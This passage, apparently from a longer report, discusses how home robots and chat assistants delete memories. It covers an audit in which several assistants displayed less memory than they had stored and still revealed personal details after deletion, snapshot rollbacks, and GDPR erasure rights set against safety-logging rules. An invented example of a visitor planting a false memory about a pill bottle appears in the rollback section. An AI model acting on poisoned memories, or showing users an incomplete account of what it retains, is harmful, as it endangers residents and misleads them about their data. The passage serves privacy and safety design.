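A robot's designers can avoid much of this by deciding in advance where to store what the robot learns. If everything learned in one home goes into a small add-on module, the household can delete the module and return to the factory weights. Doing so removes the trips to the kitchen shelf, but also the improved grip on every bottle and cup. If the manufacturer instead pools recordings from thousands of homes to train one shared network, a household cannot remove its contribution by deleting a file.

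The weights may still be the least urgent item in the table, because an intruder learns far more from a readable sentence about someone's medicine than from a robot's slight tendency to drive to the kitchen. The reason to keep personal facts out of training is that a trained tendency, unlike a stored sentence, may be impossible to remove.

### What five commercial assistants kept

The deletion tests described so far used research set-ups. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited products that people use: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. None of these is a robot. The audit used free accounts with two invented users, each with about 83 personal attributes, such as an illness, an employer or a family event. The researchers chose unusual values, so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a lucky guess, and revealed them in conversations in June and July 2026.

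The researchers first compared the memory each product displays with what it disclosed when asked about one attribute at a time. After ordinary conversations, the questions revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the displayed memory did. ChatGPT displayed about 40% of the attributes, although they found evidence that it had stored 81%. Gemini and Copilot displayed none. Claude showed no gap in this test.

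The researchers then deleted both the chat history and the saved memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows how often a direct question still produced the correct personal detail. In the second condition, users had pasted text containing cues such as "remember".

| Assistant | After ordinary conversations | After pasted text with memory cues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% |
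| Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% |

For comparison, when the researchers deleted the chat history but kept the saved memory, the rates after ordinary conversations were 35.0% for ChatGPT, 24.8% for Copilot and 10.1% for Claude. For ordinary conversations, deletion therefore worked well for Claude, moderately for ChatGPT and hardly at all for Copilot. The remaining details included medical conditions and drug use. Gemini answered no direct questions after ordinary conversations, but indirect requests drew out a personal detail 2.9% of the time.

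An outside audit cannot show where the details survived. They could have been in a hidden profile, a cache or a deletion queue that takes longer than 48 hours. Some attributes are also easier to guess because they have few possible values. A useful control would be a matching account that never received the information. AfterDeleteBench, a benchmark described by Lin and colleagues, makes this comparison for software agents.

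The result is still a warning for anyone who plans to give a home robot a page that lists its memories, with a delete button. In the invented household, an empty page would not prove that the robot has forgotten the pills. To check, the resident, or preferably an independent tester, would have to ask about the pills in several ways and watch where the robot goes.

### What a rollback also loses

A rollback restores a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole memory. It is attractive when nobody can list all the derived items, because it removes them together. Suppose a visitor planted the entry about the blue bottle on Tuesday, the household discovers it on Friday, and the robot goes back to Monday night's snapshot:

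| Invented memory | Stored on | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| The pill bottle is on the kitchen shelf | Monday | Current again, though wrong |
| The blue bottle holds the resident's pills | Tuesday | Gone |
| A friend asked the robot to delete her photo from Monday | Wednesday | The photo is back |
| The pill bottle is in the bedroom drawer | Thursday | Gone |
| Lift the handle to open the drawer | Thursday | Gone |
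| The resident received today's pills at 8:00 | Friday | Gone |

The planted entry is gone, but so are three useful memories. More frequent snapshots would not help much here, since every snapshot between Tuesday and Friday contains the planted entry.

The returning photo breaks a promise to the friend. Lin and colleagues therefore propose that a rollback should not restore the old memory exactly. Simplified, their condition is

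restored memory = P_now(old memory)

where P_now removes everything that people have since asked to delete and applies the permissions in force today. The list of deletion requests must sit outside the snapshot, or the rollback would erase the list as well.

Lin and colleagues describe a more selective method, by Wang and colleagues, that repairs only what the bad entry affected. It traces which memories and actions depended on the entry, keeps whatever has independent support and recomputes the rest. In the example, it could keep the drawer's location, which came from the resident and the camera. The method needs the same dependency records as deletion, and some faults came back after the repair.

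Researchers have paid little attention to deleting memories and undoing their effects. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only 27 offer some form of rollback. They found none that reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes.

### Actions that stay done

Restoring a robot's memory does not reverse the effects of its actions on the world around it. The guarantees of ChronoMem, a snapshot system that Lin and colleagues discuss, do not cover these outside effects. They include emails and payments for a software agent, and moved objects, spilled water and swallowed pills for a robot.

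Database engineers handle some irreversible steps with compensation, which pairs each action with another that makes up for it. Ding and colleagues report that researchers have adapted this for agents. A robot can close the drawer it opened and put a mug back, but it must remember where the mug was. A robot that overwrites old locations or deletes its history can no longer undo its mistakes this way. If the resident has already taken the wrong pills, the robot can only alert someone.

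A rollback can cause a new accident. Ding and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues on agents that restart from a saved state. The restored agent has no record of what it did after the save, so it may repeat an action such as a payment. In the invented household, the Friday rollback removed the record that the resident received her pills at 8:00. If she asks for them again at 9:00, the robot may bring a second dose.

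The remedy is to keep a separate log of actions the robot must not repeat, and to exclude that log from rollbacks. The same problem arises with deletion. If the resident has everything about her pills erased at 8:30, the robot has no record at 9:00 that she has had them. The safest response would be to stop the robot from handling medicine once it can no longer keep such a log.

### The right to erasure and the duty to keep records

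In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". It applies, for instance, if the organisation no longer needs the data, if the person withdraws the consent it relied on, or if the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a summary, guideline or graph edge about the resident's pills can also be personal data, just like the first camera record. Article 19 normally requires the organisation to report the erasure to anyone it disclosed the data to, which could include whoever runs the second robot.

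The right has exceptions. Under Article 17(3), an organisation may keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation or to bring or defend legal claims.

One possible source of such an obligation is the EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. Annex III contains three relevant requirements:

- Machinery must be able to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload.
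- If the control system has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operates with some autonomy, the machinery must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems. It must retain these data for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct such machinery so that it stays safe, and the control system must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space.

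The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot sold to a care home is therefore more clearly covered than one sold to the invented household. It is also unclear whether a robot that changes only its written notes, and never its weights, counts as self-evolving.

These duties conflict with erasure less than they seem to. The records concern safety systems, and the regulation allows their use only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A record such as "The arm stopped because a person was within 30 cm" could meet that purpose without a name, a face or a prescription. The regulation therefore gives a manufacturer no reason to keep a detailed record of the household's daily life for a year.

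Deletion is harder to handle when a memory has caused an accident. Suppose the robot has brought the resident her daughter's pills and the resident, upset, wants everything about her medicine deleted. But an investigator would need the false entry about the blue bottle, its source and the plan that followed. The safety log would not contain them, because every movement was safe. Ding and colleagues describe the same conflict in software, where a permanent, unchangeable log is best for auditing but makes erasure impossible.

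One workable compromise is to keep a record but stop the robot from using it. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation to restrict its use of their data, including when they need the data for a legal claim. The organisation then stores the data but mostly may not use it. For the robot, that would mean moving the relevant entries into a sealed file that the planner cannot read, so the robot would stop acting on them at once. The file would be deleted once the claim is settled.

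For routine operation, Lin and colleagues allow software to keep the dependency record without the memory's content. The log might then show that entry 4812 determined the destination on Thursday and that the resident deleted it on Friday. An investigator could establish that a memory caused the trip, but not what the memory contained. However, Ding and colleagues note that the pattern of deletions can leak information. For example, someone could easily infer a daily routine from an entry missing at 8:00 every morning.

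*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that some systems should not keep complete records, because the likely harm exceeds their diagnostic value. This seems right for images from a robot in a bedroom or bathroom, but it is less convincing for a short note of which medicine the robot handed to whom.

### Visitors who never agreed

The resident can open the settings, but a friend who comes for coffee has no account, can't see the displayed memory and may not know that the robot stores anything. In the European Union, the right to erasure belongs to the person the data are about, whether or not that person owns the robot. The friend could use this right to ask a company that decides how the robot's data are stored and used to erase their data.

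She may have no such right against the resident. The GDPR does not apply to what people do in the course of a "purely personal or household activity", but it does apply to companies that provide the means for such activity. If all the memory stays on a robot in a private home and no company has access to it, the friend may have to rely on the resident's goodwill. A care home's operator could not use this exemption.

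Finding all the entries about the friend is also difficult. The obvious method is to store a description of her face, but that would be more sensitive than the data it helps to delete. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, organisations need not keep additional information merely to identify someone for this purpose. If the robot has recorded her only as "a visitor", the company may be unable to act unless she supplies details such as the date and time of her visit.

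Many entries also concern two people. "The daughter moved the resident's pills to the bedroom drawer" is about the daughter's behaviour and the resident's health. If the daughter has it erased, the resident loses the record of where her medicine is. Rewriting it as "the pills are in the bedroom drawer" would remove the mention of the daughter and keep the location, provided the software does not retain the old version.

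It is easier not to store such information in the first place. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collects 179 cases in which users of chat assistants wanted something forgotten, and presents a filter that keeps chosen categories of information out of memory while leaving them available in the current conversation. The 15 people who tried the filter found it more trustworthy than deleting entries afterwards. But the account holder chooses the categories, so visitors to the home have no say in them.

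A robot could apply the same idea to visitors by default. It would use the camera to avoid bumping into the friend, then discard what it had recorded about her when the session ended. If she told it where a bottle belongs, it would need to store only the label "from a visitor" with that claim, which is enough for the household to treat the claim with caution.
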